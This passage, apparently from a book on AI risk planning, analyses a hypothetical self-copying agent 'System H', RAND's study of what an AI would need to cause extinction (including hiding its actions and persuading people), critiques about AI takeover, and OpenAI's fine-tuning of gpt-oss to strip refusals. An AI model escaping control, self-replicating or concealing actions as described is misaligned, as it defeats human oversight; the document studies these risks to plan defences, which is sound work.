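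Physical and logistical limits still apply to a worst case. H needs computers, electricity and someone to pay for them. If 40 copies each have enough money to run for 30 days, they can run for at most 40 × 30 = 1,200 copy-days in total unless they get more money. An analyst who thinks H could earn or steal money should add this as a separate assumption and give evidence for it.

*The Rise of the Futurists* (Montgomery and Nelson, 2020) takes two rules from the study of counterfactual history that are helpful for limiting the worst case. The first is to rewrite the future as little as possible, avoiding heroic assumptions about technology. The second is to include only events that are possible given what organisations and political systems can currently manage. It would be unrealistic, for instance, to assume that an army adopts a new AI system quickly and perfectly.

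These rules can be too strict when applied to the AI itself. Montgomery and Nelson advised against assuming machine-learning methods that did not yet exist, and an analyst who followed this advice in 2020 might well have ruled out the agents that broke into Hugging Face. It seems better to hold H to today's limits on money, hardware and institutions while letting its abilities vary.

The analyst can then work backwards from the harm to what H would need. To reach 560 copy-days, someone or something must have installed the weights 40 times, opened accounts with the hosts and paid for an average of about two weeks of service per copy. The developer's staff must also have missed the problem for eight days. Critics can check these requirements, and the developer can try to prevent them from being met.

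The last step is to set a boundary on the worst case and state it. In this example, the analyst considers no more than 40 copies, no government that helps H and no new source of money. Cases outside the boundary may still be possible, and a colleague can analyse them separately. But the boundary needs a reason, such as the number of suitable machines the hosts have free. Otherwise, an analyst could exclude whatever the developer does not want to pay to prepare for.

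### RAND's study of extinction

In 2025 a team at RAND studied human extinction, which is about the largest harm anyone could choose as a worst case. Michael Vermeer, the scientist who led the team, describes the work in his Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. A single convincing scenario would have disproved the hypothesis, so they tried to construct one.

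They examined nuclear war, engineered disease and deliberate heating of the climate, and used a strict definition of extinction. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. The team also considered only whether AI could succeed (capability, in Singer's equation) and set aside whether it would try (intent).

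According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the team's report, the researchers found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. They could not determine whether disease was a likely extinction risk, but they could not rule it out. Vermeer goes slightly further in an article, calling disease a plausible extinction threat. The researchers described deliberate heating as "a potential falsification of our hypothesis" because it could in principle make the planet uninhabitable, though they were unsure how AI would be instrumental. Vermeer concludes that it would be very hard, but not impossible, for AI to cause extinction.

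Working backwards, the team found that an AI would need:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over key physical systems, such as weapons or factories
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide its actions
- the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it

If it lacked any of these, they concluded, it would fail. Nor could any of their scenarios happen by accident.

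This list is more useful to a planner than the overall verdict because it suggests what to test and protect. For example, H can keep itself running on rented computers, but people still supply the electricity and replace broken parts, so H does not meet the last requirement. The verdict also led Vermeer to recommend reducing nuclear arsenals and improving pandemic surveillance, which would be worthwhile even if AI never became a threat. He also argues against shutting AI down, but that argument depends on weighing AI's benefits, which the study did not do.

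The team declined to ask whether AI would try to cause extinction, and then listed having that objective as a requirement. This is consistent, but it means that the study can't be used to estimate how likely AI is to have the objective. It would be wrong to cite the study as evidence that AI is harmless because it lacks the objective, or that AI is hostile because some routes to extinction might work.

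The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit that tries to draw public attention to such dangers, objected that the team had chosen the wrong threshold. People who seize power seldom kill everyone to do it. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the population. The Observatory argued that once an AI had taken control, it could cause extinction later by any means, without needing to hurry. The Observatory also saw no reason why an AI far more intelligent than the researchers would keep to the routes they had examined.

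The Observatory is right that an AI could take control without being able to kill everyone. Loss of control would be a grave harm even if everyone survived, and RAND's findings offer little reassurance about it. But the Dutch example is weaker than it looks, because a German army was already in the country and could occupy it. An AI would need some equivalent of that army, and an analyst should work backwards from a takeover to identify it.

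The complaint about unexamined routes is harder to act on. The Sociable quotes the RAND team acknowledging that an adversary might combine several methods, so the list was incomplete even by the team's own account. But if critics can always respond to a failed scenario by saying that a cleverer AI would find another, no evidence could count against the threat. Planners can protect against the methods on the list while accepting that it is incomplete.

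### Testing a worst case before a release

Developers can sometimes test a worst case instead of arguing about it. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss, an open-weight model, in August 2025. Anyone can download, retrain and run an open-weight model, and the developer cannot take the copies back. Developers of earlier open models had estimated possible harms by reporting how often the released version refused dangerous requests, which reveals little about what a determined person could modify the model to do.

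In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) played the attacker by retraining the larger version of gpt-oss, first to stop refusing requests and then to be as capable as possible in biology and computer hacking. Their imagined attacker had expertise in machine learning, good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. This limit was sensible because an attacker who could build such a model would gain much less from the release of gpt-oss.

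The researchers judged how dangerous the retrained model was in absolute terms by comparing it with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The researchers also compared gpt-oss with open models from DeepSeek and other Chinese developers to judge how much its release would add to what attackers already had.

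Removing the refusals was easy, and the model kept its general abilities. In biology, the retrained model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's tests and did worse on the others. On tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it performed about as well as o3 on average and scored 3 to 5 points above a DeepSeek model that could browse the web. It was well behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. In hacking, the extra training made little difference. The model scored below o3, and no model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

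Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little biological capability but would not significantly advance what the best models could do. They say these results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

This was a much better worst case than most because it specified an attacker, a budget and a comparison, and the results could have counted against the release. The results are still uncertain. OpenAI did not retrain the competing models, so it probably overstated how much gpt-oss added, but it also used fairly small datasets and simple tools, so it may have understated what a skilled attacker could achieve. It was also testing its own product, although SecureBio, METR and others gave feedback.

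Comparing a model with existing open models can also miss risk that builds up over many releases. If each release raises the best available score by three points, each developer can truthfully say that its model adds little, but after ten releases the best score is 30 points higher. For this reason, Wallace and colleagues recommend considering absolute risk as well. They also warn that even small open models might reach the High level if progress continues at a similar pace. A developer therefore has to repeat the test for each release.

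A developer worried about H could run a similar test on an existing agent. It could spend a fixed budget training the agent to install itself on other machines within a sealed network, then compare the result with what publicly available agents can do.

### The reasonable worst case and Covid-19

Governments usually plan for a "reasonable worst case", a severe outcome that is still plausible enough to plan for, rather than the worst they can imagine. Before the Covid-19 pandemic, British officials built their national risk assessments around such cases. In 2014 and 2016 they excluded any risk with less than a 1-in-20,000 chance of occurring within five years. The lowest of the invented estimates for H multiplied to a 0.00005 chance of catastrophe, exactly 1 in 20,000, so H would have narrowly stayed on the list even with those figures.

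The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* (2024) is highly critical of how officials used this method. They had only two reasonable worst cases for infectious disease. In the 2019 assessment, one was an influenza pandemic that killed 820,000 people, and the other was an outbreak of a new disease other than influenza that killed 200. Covid-19 matched neither case, because it was a new disease of the second kind but spread on the scale of a pandemic. Officials had based the smaller outbreak on SARS, a coronavirus that spread in 2002 and 2003, but the Inquiry found that SARS and a later coronavirus, MERS, had made a coronavirus outbreak at pandemic scale foreseeable.

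The influenza case also left out anything the government might do to stop the disease from spreading, because officials found the effects hard to predict. As a result, planners concentrated on coping with mass illness and death, and gave too little thought to the testing, tracing and isolation that might have prevented some of it. The prediction that H's copies would pass a billion in 30 days has the same fault. A worst case without a response can be a useful baseline, but the planner also needs a version in which people respond.

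Responses can do harm too. Lockdown was partly responsible for a 25% fall in Britain's GDP between February and April 2020, and the risk assessments had not covered its side effects. An equivalent response to H might be to order five hosting companies to disconnect all their customers. That would stop the copies, but it might also take down a hospital's booking system, even if the order was meant to protect hospitals.

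Officials described the reasonable worst case as a scenario, not a prediction, but people sometimes treated it as a prediction anyway. A 2010 review of the swine flu response had already warned that readers might make this mistake. Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning* reports that Mark Sedwill, the former head of the civil service, told the Inquiry that the government was slow to act early in the Covid outbreak partly because it focused too much on how likely the reasonable worst case was.

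The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended using a wider range of scenarios and paying more attention to prevention, connected risks and vulnerable people. It also wanted planners to use the risk to decide which capabilities they need, and to use the capabilities they have to reassess the size of the risk. For example, if agreements with hosts cut the average removal time for H from three days to one, the ordinary case falls from 60 copy-days to 20, and the planner should revise the assessment.

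Katharine Hammond, who ran the secretariat responsible for the assessments, told the Inquiry that the secretariat did not have the capacity for many pandemic scenarios. Her point was fair, since every scenario takes work and the Inquiry had the benefit of hindsight, but adding one non-influenza pandemic would have covered much of the gap. Similarly, a planner who has studied only H should add a different kind of case, such as a thousand weaker agents that cannot run for a month but are harder to find.

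The Inquiry also said that planners should give less weight to likelihood, because unlikely events can still have huge effects. Taken too far, this advice would allow any sufficiently terrible story onto the list, which was the weakness in Roache's defence of speculation. Likelihood seems most useful as a rough test of which scenarios to include. Planners can then decide how much work each scenario deserves based on its likely impact and how prepared people are for it.

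### Imagined scenarios and insurance estimates

Even a rough test of likelihood requires someone to estimate the chance of an event that has never happened. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving this job to insurance underwriters, who estimate how likely a loss is and how large it would be. The paper divides catastrophes into those that have occurred, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has imagined. An analyst who relies only on the historical record will miss the last two kinds.

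Under one proposal, one team writes detailed accounts of possible AI catastrophes, underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each, and decision-makers use a summary of the results. The teams then repeat the process so that they miss fewer possible events over time. American terrorism insurance offers a precedent. The US government has asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imagined radioactive bomb in Atlanta, specifying the time of day and wind direction. The insurers could not look up past losses from such an attack, but they knew which buildings and workers they covered in the area.

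In the simplest version of the mathematics, catastrophes occur at random at a steady average rate, and the size of each loss is independent of the others. The total loss over t years is the sum of the individual losses:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

Here N(t) is the number of catastrophes in that time and each Z is the loss from one of them. The expected total loss is the yearly rate times the number of years times the average loss. If underwriters thought H would escape once in 100 years on average and each escape would cost £500 million, the expected loss over five years would be 0.01 × 5 × £500 million = £25 million. An estimate based only on past escapes of H would be zero. That is surely too low, but the £25 million is no more reliable than the guess about the rate.

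Montgomery and Nelson worry about what they call "possibilistic" thinking, in which planners replace probabilities with imagined futures, but they do not reject it. In a 2001 exercise called Dark Winter, American officials worked through an imagined smallpox attack and discovered, among other things, that hospitals could not cope with a sudden surge of patients. That was worth knowing whatever the chance of an attack. But a frightening story can make people forget how unlikely it is. Adding detail also tends to make a story seem more probable, even though, by the chain rule of probability, "H escapes over a bank holiday using a contractor's password" cannot be more likely than "H escapes".

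These mistakes can lead to harmful policies. Montgomery and Nelson cite a finding that 90% of RAND's nuclear war scenarios in 1960 assumed a surprise attack on the United States, which was highly unlikely. They argue that planning for such an attack led the country to keep nuclear weapons on hair-trigger alert, which made accidental use more likely. They also criticise the "one percent doctrine", under which officials treat a 1% chance of a threat as a certainty, and blame it for excessive vigilance about Iraq's weapons programmes. Applying the doctrine to the yearly chance of H escaping would raise the expected five-year loss from £25 million to £2.5 billion without any new evidence.

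Carpenter and colleagues want scenarios that are "thick" with causal detail, and Montgomery and Nelson's warning applies directly to these. The proposal includes some protection, since the underwriters work independently of the writers and the teams study several kinds of risk at once, so no single story dominates. Carpenter and colleagues argue that this would also reduce excessive pessimism, because the underwriters can give an implausible story a low probability. This may work, but they support it with a mathematical model, not a trial, and underwriters who read a vivid story may be as impressed by it as anyone else. A simple precaution would be to ask the underwriters for the probability of the bare event, such as H running outside for a week, before they see the story.

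Underwriters would probably be more help in estimating the size of a loss than its probability. They could use records of earlier failures, whatever their cause, to estimate the cost of a hospital losing its booking system for a week. They have no such records for H escaping, so they should give a range for that probability.

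## Deciding what to do about a worst case

Knowing how bad System H could be does not settle what to do about it. Somebody has to compare the available courses of action, and people who agree on every fact may still choose differently because they follow different decision rules. An invented example shows how far apart the rules can be. Suppose a government has three options:

- Continue: developers go on building longer-running agents and make no special preparations.
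- Prepare with triggers: developers go on building, but with a contingency plan and a set of triggers. A trigger is an observable event or test result, named in advance, that sets off a planned action such as halting a project.
- Suppress: the government bans such agents now, before there is evidence that any particular one is dangerous.

How well each option turns out depends on which of three cases is true of agents like H. They may be benign. They may be dangerous but give a warning, such as a failed test, in time for people to act. Or they may be dangerous and give no sign until the damage has begun.

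| | Benign | Hazard with warning | Hazard without warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 100 | −1,000 | −1,000 |
| Prepare with triggers | 90 | 60 | −800 |
| Suppress | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The units are arbitrary, and zero stands for a world without such agents. Preparation lowers the score by 10 points if the agents are benign. If they are harmful, preparation lets developers stop in time and keep most of the benefits when a warning comes, but it reduces the damage only a little when none does. Suppression scores zero in every case because it prevents both the benefits and the harm.

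### Expected value, maximin and minimax regret

The expected value of an option is its average payoff, weighting each payoff by the probability of the state it belongs to. Suppose the probabilities are 0.85 for benign, 0.12 for a hazard with warning and 0.03 for a hazard without warning. Then:

- Continue: 0.85 × 100 − 0.12 × 1,000 − 0.03 × 1,000 = −65
- Prepare: 0.85 × 90 + 0.12 × 60 − 0.03 × 800 = 59.7
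- Suppress: 0

Preparation wins. Continuing comes out worse than a ban, so this rule does not automatically side with developers.

The obvious objection is that nobody knows these probabilities. Maximin does not require them, because the rule is to choose the row with the highest worst payoff. The worst payoffs are −1,000 for continuing, −800 for preparing and 0 for suppressing, so the choice is suppression. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* explains that maximin does not even require numerical payoffs, only a ranking of outcomes from best to worst.

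Minimax regret also requires no probabilities, but it counts missed benefits as well as harms. An option's regret in a given state is the difference between its value and the value of the best option in that state. For example, if the agents are benign, continuing has a value of 100 and suppression has a value of 0, so suppression has a regret of 100.

| Regret | Benign | Hazard with warning | Hazard without warning | Largest |
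|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 0 | 1,060 | 1,000 | 1,060 |
| Prepare with triggers | 10 | 0 | 800 | 800 |
| Suppress | 100 | 60 | 0 | 100 |

The rule picks the option whose largest regret is smallest, which is again suppression.

Maximin and minimax regret would give the same answer even if the chance of a hazard without warning were one in a billion. Preparation would then have an expected value of about 86, and a government following either rule would give that up to avoid a loss that would almost certainly never happen.

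### What happens if a ban moves the work elsewhere

The table assumes that a ban works. But a ban could stop only careful developers, while careless ones in other countries take over the work and build a dangerous version of H. In this scenario, the careful developers would have built a safe version first if they had continued. This adds a fourth state to the table, in which continuing is worth 100, preparing is worth 90 and suppressing is worth −1,000.

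| | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | −1,000 | 1,060 |
| Prepare with triggers | −800 | 800 |
| Suppress | −1,000 | 1,100 |

Preparation is now the best option under both maximin and minimax regret. The analyst reversed the recommendation by adding a column to the table for a fourth state, even though nobody had discovered anything new about H or argued that this state was likely.

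The choice also depends on the size of the new loss from displaced work. A planner using maximin would abandon suppression only if that loss exceeded 800, while one using minimax regret would abandon it above 700. At a loss of 750, the first planner would choose suppression and the second would choose preparation.

Someone who favours a verified worldwide halt will dispute the fourth state. If inspectors could check every large computing site in every country, careless developers would have nowhere to go, so the extra column would describe a badly designed ban and not the halt they want. The objection is fair, and if they are right about inspection, the column should go and both rules again favour suppression. The disagreement is then about whether verification would work, which no decision rule can settle. But the table would also have to list a worldwide halt as a separate option, with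 its own drawbacks and chances of failure, and a government that can only legislate at home cannot choose that option.

A critic of preparation could also add a column, in which a rehearsal teaches criminals how to run copies of H, for a loss of 1,000. Every option would then have a worst payoff of −1,000, and maximin could not choose among them. An analyst who uses either rule therefore needs a reason for including each state, just as the worst case needed a stated boundary.

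### How likely and how bad

Expected value responds more gradually to changes in the table. Keep the chance of a hazard with warning at 0.12, and let p be the chance of a hazard without warning. The benign state has the remaining 0.88 − p, so the expected value of preparation is

90 × (0.88 − p) + 60 × 0.12 − 800p = 86.4 − 890p

Suppression scores zero, which is higher than preparation's score once p exceeds 86.4 / 890, or about 9.7%. If preparation's loss without warning is 80,000 instead of 800, the expression becomes 86.4 − 80,090p and the threshold falls to about 0.11%.

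The earlier estimates for H range from 0.005% to 7.5%. If we use them as values of p, they are all below the 9.7% threshold for a loss of 800, so anyone whose estimate is in that range could support preparation. For a loss of 80,000, the threshold is 0.11%, which falls inside the range, so it is worth gathering better evidence about p.

Some people think it is reasonable to lean towards pessimism when probabilities are vague. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two ways to defend this. One is ambiguity aversion, or deciding as though the probabilities were unfavourable when nobody can assign precise ones. The other is risk avoidance, or giving extra weight to worse outcomes.

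Gamma-maximin, which *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart, 2025) lists among the conservative choice rules, turns ambiguity aversion into a calculation. The analyst gives a range of probabilities, finds each option's lowest expected value within that range, and picks the option whose lowest value is highest. If p could be anything from 1% to 12%, the lowest expected value of preparation is 86.4 − 890 × 0.12 = −20.4, so the analyst picks suppression, whose lowest expected value is zero.

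But the analyst should be equally pessimistic about the ban. Suppose the chance that it moves the work to careless developers is between 1% and 10%, and that this probability is taken from the benign state. Preparation earns 90 in either state, so its lowest value is still −20.4, but suppression's lowest value is now −0.10 × 1,000 = −100. Preparation is again the better choice, so pessimism about AI favours suppression only if the analyst is less pessimistic about the effects of suppression.

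### Robust decision making

Robust decision making helps people invent better options, which none of these rules does, and it relies less on a single best guess. Its users look for options that do reasonably well compared with the alternatives, whatever happens. Lempert and Popper, who helped develop it at RAND, trace it to the early 1990s, when they were working separately on climate change and on eastern Europe's move to market economies. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) ask which actions today would be consistent with our long-term interests, rather than what the long-term future will bring.

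Analysts test each option against a wide range of plausible futures, usually with a computer, and look for the conditions in which it fails to meet their goals. They then change the option to fix those failures and test it again. A small version of this test for H might vary the chance of a hazard without warning and the size of the loss. Each cell below gives the expected value of preparation. The value of suppression is always zero.

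| Loss without warning | p = 0.1% | p = 1% | p = 3% | p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 86 | 78 | 60 | −3 |
| 8,000 | 78 | 6 | −156 | −723 |
| 80,000 | 6 | −715 | −2,316 | −7,923 |

Preparation beats suppression in half of the twelve cases, but the analyst chose the table's rows and columns, so that fraction is not the probability that preparation is right. The table is useful because it shows that preparation fails wherever a large loss might come without warning.

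Suppose better monitoring would give a warning in half of the cases that now come without one. At the original probabilities, the expected value of preparation would rise from 59.7 to 72.6, so the monitoring would be worth buying if it costs less than 12.9 points. For H, better monitoring might mean having hosting companies report unexplained transfers of model weights within hours.

The method still depends on what counts as acceptable. If acceptable means within 100 points of the best choice, suppression passes in all three original states. If the analyst adds a state in which the work moves to careless developers, suppression fails in that state, and preparation fails in the state where a hazard comes without warning. Under a stricter standard of 50 points, suppression also fails in the benign state and in the state where a warning comes. The analyst should set the standard before seeing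 which option it favours.

A ban can be redesigned in the same way. *Shaping the Future* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2005) recommends policies with built-in mechanisms that change them as circumstances change, such as a safety valve that keeps emissions cuts from becoming too expensive. A ban on month-long agents could similarly lapse unless the legislature renewed it each year, or apply only while rival countries observed it. *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, Warren and colleagues, 2016) applied the method to the mix of munitions that armed forces should buy and found a strategy that was robust across a wide range of futures. This shows that the method can answer a practical question, though only for the futures the team considered.

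### The precautionary principle

Treaties and regulations seldom name a decision rule and more often appeal to the precautionary principle, whose basic idea is "better safe than sorry". Its many versions differ greatly in what they require. The 1992 Rio Declaration says that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The Wingspread statement, which a conference of scientists, lawyers, officials and environmentalists drew up in 1998, calls for precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

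The Rio version of the precautionary principle would support a contingency plan for H, but it requires very little. Turner and Hartzell (2004) point out in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* that someone who takes no precautions at all complies with it, provided they don't give scientific uncertainty as their reason.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that the strong version of the principle is "literally paralyzing" because every available step, including doing nothing, creates some risk. For example, a government that must avoid risky action can neither allow AI agents that run for a month nor ban them.

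The payoff table shows this. The philosopher Martin Peterson proposes ruling out any option that has some chance, however small, of an outcome below a fixed level. If that level is −500, the rule excludes continuing and preparing under the three original states and leaves only suppression. Once the work can move to careless developers, the rule excludes suppression too, so the government has no permitted option.

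Neil Manson, another philosopher, reached a similar conclusion using Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because unbelief might lead to eternal suffering. The standard reply is that there may instead be a God who punishes people for believing out of self-interest. As Turner and Hartzell recount, Manson applied this reply to what he called the catastrophe principle, which requires precaution whenever a catastrophe is possible. The precaution could always lead to a catastrophe too. H might destroy civilisation, but a ban on H might prevent someone from building the only system that could have stopped a plague. If possibility alone is enough to require precaution, the case for the ban and the case against it cancel out.

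Manson's objection seems decisive against anyone who relies on possibility alone, but it is weaker once there is evidence, because the evidence may be stronger for one of the two catastrophes than for the other. Agents have already broken into other companies' computers, but nobody has described a plague that only H could stop. However, Turner and Hartzell note that the more evidence the principle requires, the less guidance it gives on the uncertain cases it was meant for.

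### When maximin is reasonable

Supporters of precaution have also tried to make the principle precise, several of them by using maximin. Years earlier, the philosopher John Rawls had used this rule to derive principles of justice, and the economist John Harsanyi had criticised him for it. *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (Harsanyi 1975) argued that the rule "would lead to absurd decisions". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a simple case in which one option yields 7 or 6, depending on the circumstances, and another yields 15 or 5. Maximin favours the first because its worst result is better, even if the chance of the favourable circumstances is 99%. This means giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. The rule would also make it hard to justify crossing a road to buy lunch, since the worst outcome is being killed.

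The philosopher Stephen Gardiner accepts that maximin is a poor general rule and defends it only under four conditions, which he adapts from Rawls:

1. Nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes, or only very unreliable ones.
2. The decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes are realistic possibilities.

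Gardiner's everyday example is buying insurance. For H, the first condition more or less holds. The third holds if a loss of 800 is unacceptable, and the fourth depends on how carefully the analyst chose the states. The second is the hardest to judge. A government might not mind losing month-long agents that would mainly write marketing emails, but if the agents would speed up cancer research, the 90 points represent people's lives. In the four-state table, suppression does not even guarantee an acceptable minimum.

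Daniel Steel, a philosopher of science who defends a version of the principle, thinks Gardiner's conditions make the decision too easy. He argues in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* that when a precaution gives up almost nothing and is sure to prevent a catastrophe, rules that usually conflict will all recommend it. The table for H illustrates this. If the benefits of the agents were a hundredth as large, preparation would yield 0.9 or 0.6 instead of 90 or 60. Its expected value at the original probabilities would be about −23, so expected value, maximin and minimax regret would all favour suppression. Gardiner's conditions are therefore good for recognising easy cases, but they give little help when a ban would mean giving up a lot.

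Supporters disagree about whether maximin is the right rule. The economists Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke preferred minimax regret because it gives some weight to forgone benefits. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson replied with the example of a dying lake. Adding iron acetate might save the lake, might be unnecessary or might fail, and it would harm animals that drink the water. He valued the death of the lake at −12 and the harm to the animals at −5. The worst outcome is −17 if people add the chemical and −12 if they do nothing, so under maximin they should do nothing. The largest regret is 5 for adding it and 7 for doing nothing, so under minimax regret they should add it. Steel concludes that a principle meant to guide policy cannot be identical to two rules that contradict each other.

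### Steel's test

Steel answers the charge of paralysis with a consistency test, under which the rule that recommends a precaution must not also forbid it. The analyst specifies how serious a harm must be, how much evidence there must be for it, and what people should do in response, then checks whether the resulting rule forbids that response.

*Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (2017) quotes a version of the principle that an analyst could try on H. Under this version, people should phase out or significantly restrict any activity that could lead to a catastrophe by a scientifically plausible mechanism. H could cause a catastrophe by a plausible mechanism, so the rule recommends a ban. But if a ban could also plausibly move the work to careless developers who then cause a catastrophe, the rule forbids the ban too. A supporter of the ban would have to show that this second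 mechanism is implausible, for instance because inspectors would catch the relocated work.

Under a more modest rule, if an agent copies itself to another machine in repeated tests without anyone telling it to, its developer must keep it on a sealed network until the developer has fixed the problem. Sealing off one agent might drive away some of the developer's customers, but there is no comparable evidence that it would cause a catastrophe, so the rule passes. Steel adds an efficiency test, under which people should choose, from the precautions that pass, the one with the smallest downsides. A sealed network would then be preferable to deleting the agent if both gave enough protection.

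Simply raising the standard of evidence would not have solved the problem. Steel points out that a fixed threshold still produces a contradiction whenever the evidence against the precaution also meets the threshold.

The test depends heavily on what counts as a "catastrophe". *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, a review of Steel's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, apparently by Manson himself, objects that Steel leaves the word unclear. Steel treats severe harm to many millions of people from climate change as a catastrophe, but not the 1% to 3.5% of world output that an effective carbon tax might cost by 2050. Most people would agree about both, but would be less likely to agree about losing a decade of medical research, so someone could make a ban on AI pass or fail by adjusting the definition. It would be better to define a catastrophe in the payoff table, for example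 as any loss above 500, before applying the test.

The review also warns that Steel's approach could count the same harm two or three times, because scientists would lean towards caution in their findings and regulators would then apply a cautious rule to them. This could easily happen with H too. If an analyst raises p from 3% to 10% "to be safe", suppression narrowly replaces preparation as the option with the best expected value. An official who doesn't know about that adjustment and adds another safety margin counts the same worry twice.

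Steel's case for precaution is partly historical. Regulators have often reacted late to hazards, while many alleged examples of excessive precaution were mild or involved no regulation. One supposed excess was a warning label on American products containing saccharin. This history is good evidence that governments tend to wait too long when an activity's benefits come soon and its harms come later. It is weaker support for banning H today, because it supports acting on early evidence more than acting before there is any. Many of the late reactions concerned substances already in use, such as asbestos, whose effects doctors could study.

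### Is extinction just a larger loss?

Entering extinction in the table as −80,000 may seem to leave out what makes it different from other disasters. After an ordinary disaster, survivors can rebuild, compensate the victims and learn from the mistake. Extinction leaves nobody to do any of this and also prevents everything people might have done later.

Extinction also weakens the case for using averages. The economist Alan Randall, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, argues that ordinary risk management depends on the law of large numbers, which makes average losses predictable over many cases. An insurer can survive a house fire because thousands of other customers have paid premiums, but humanity has no such pool. In *What philosophy can tell us about dealing with uncertainty, systemic risk and potential catastrophe*, Read defends precaution with a related argument about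 the risk of ruin. A gamble with a good average return can still be foolish to repeat if one loss would make it impossible to continue. If each new generation of AI carried an independent 1% chance of extinction, the chance of surviving 100 generations would be 0.99^100, or about 37%.

This reply is correct that extinction can't simply be traded against cheaper software. Some philosophers go further and say that certain outcomes are so bad that no gain can outweigh them. On that view, the 100 and the 90 in the table hardly matter, and the government should choose whichever option has the lowest chance of extinction. Even if extinction were counted as infinitely bad, the government would still have to compare the chances, because every option, including a ban, has some chance of extinction and so would have an expected value of minus infinity.

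A ban is not automatically better in that comparison. Suppose the catastrophes are all extinctions, and multiply the losses of 800 and 1,000 by 100. With a 3% chance of a hazard without warning, preparation has an expected value of about −2,316. If the chance that a ban leads to extinction through careless developers is q, the ban's expected value is −100,000q, so preparation is better only if q exceeds about 2.3%. Higher stakes increase the danger from displaced work and the danger from H by the same factor. They also make it more valuable to design a ban that careless developers cannot escape.

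The probability must also refer to the same event as the loss. Multiplying a 3% chance that H does serious harm without warning by the loss from extinction is an easy mistake. If only 1 in 100 of those hazards would lead to extinction, the chance of extinction is 0.03%. With a loss of 80,000 from extinction and 800 from the other hazards, the expected value of preparation is about 36, which is still higher than that of a ban that works perfectly. RAND's finding that extinction would be very hard for AI to achieve is a reason to keep the two probabilities separate, but it gives no basis for the 1 in 100 figure.

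Irreversible outcomes are also a reason to keep options open. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that if people may learn more later, a choice they can reverse has extra value, which economists call its option value. Suppose that a temporary halt would reveal for certain which of the three original states is true. The government could then continue if the agents were benign, prepare if a warning would come, and suppress if no warning would come. With the original payoffs and probabilities, this is worth 0.85 × 100 + 0.12 × 60 + 0.03 × 0 = 92.2 before subtracting any losses from the halt itself. Preparing straight away is worth 59.7, so the halt would be worthwhile if those losses were less than 32.5 points.

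Researchers would learn much less from a real halt, partly because they learn about agents by building and testing them. A halt could also push work towards careless developers while it lasted. But even someone who would otherwise choose a permanent ban has reason to prefer a temporary one if it would produce useful evidence. Option value is also a reason to avoid irreversible steps, such as publishing a dangerous model's weights or deleting the only copy of a system that investigators have not finished studying.

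## Writing a contingency plan with triggers

A developer preparing for System H needs a plan that tired staff can follow in the middle of the night. Triggers define when to start. Without them, staff have to decide during the emergency how bad things must get before anyone acts, and some of the people deciding will badly want to carry on.

### The parts of a plan

The plan starts with an event, which should be described without its cause. "Copies of an agent are running on computers we do not control" is a good description because the first steps in responding are the same however the copies got there.

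The next step is to write the trigger. It should be based on a measurement, so the plan should specify who runs the test, how often, and what they count. If the trigger is only "if the agent becomes dangerous", two managers could read the same logs and disagree about whether it had happened. Small tests can easily miss a capability the agent has. If the trigger is five successes in ten trials, an agent that succeeds half the time on average will score four or fewer in about 38% of test sessions, and the plan won't start. Lowering the trigger to three successes reduces that to about 5%.

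The trigger also has to leave enough time to act. Suppose agreements with hosting companies take six months to sign, and agents' success rate rises by one in ten every two months. A developer who wants the agreements in place before agents reach eight in ten has to start when they reach five in ten. Scores sometimes jump, which is another reason to set the trigger at three in ten.

The plan should name a person to decide what to do when a trigger is met, name a deputy, and let either act without asking permission. Their response should match the strength of the warning sign, so that a weak sign leads to a small step that staff can reverse. They will also need resources such as money, contracts and people on call, as well as a list of whom to tell and how soon, including anyone who might be harmed.

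People tend to leave out the condition for standing down. It is best to set it in advance, because after two weeks of lost work there will be strong pressure to restart. The plan also needs a review date, since staff and models change, and a rehearsal to test whether it works.

### A one-page plan for System H

This plan is for a fictional developer that rents computers from five hosting companies. A real plan would list names and phone numbers instead of the job titles.

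Event: copies of a long-running agent are operating, or may soon be able to operate, on computers the developer does not control.

| | Level 1: ability | Level 2: attempt | Level 3: escape |
|---|---|---|---|
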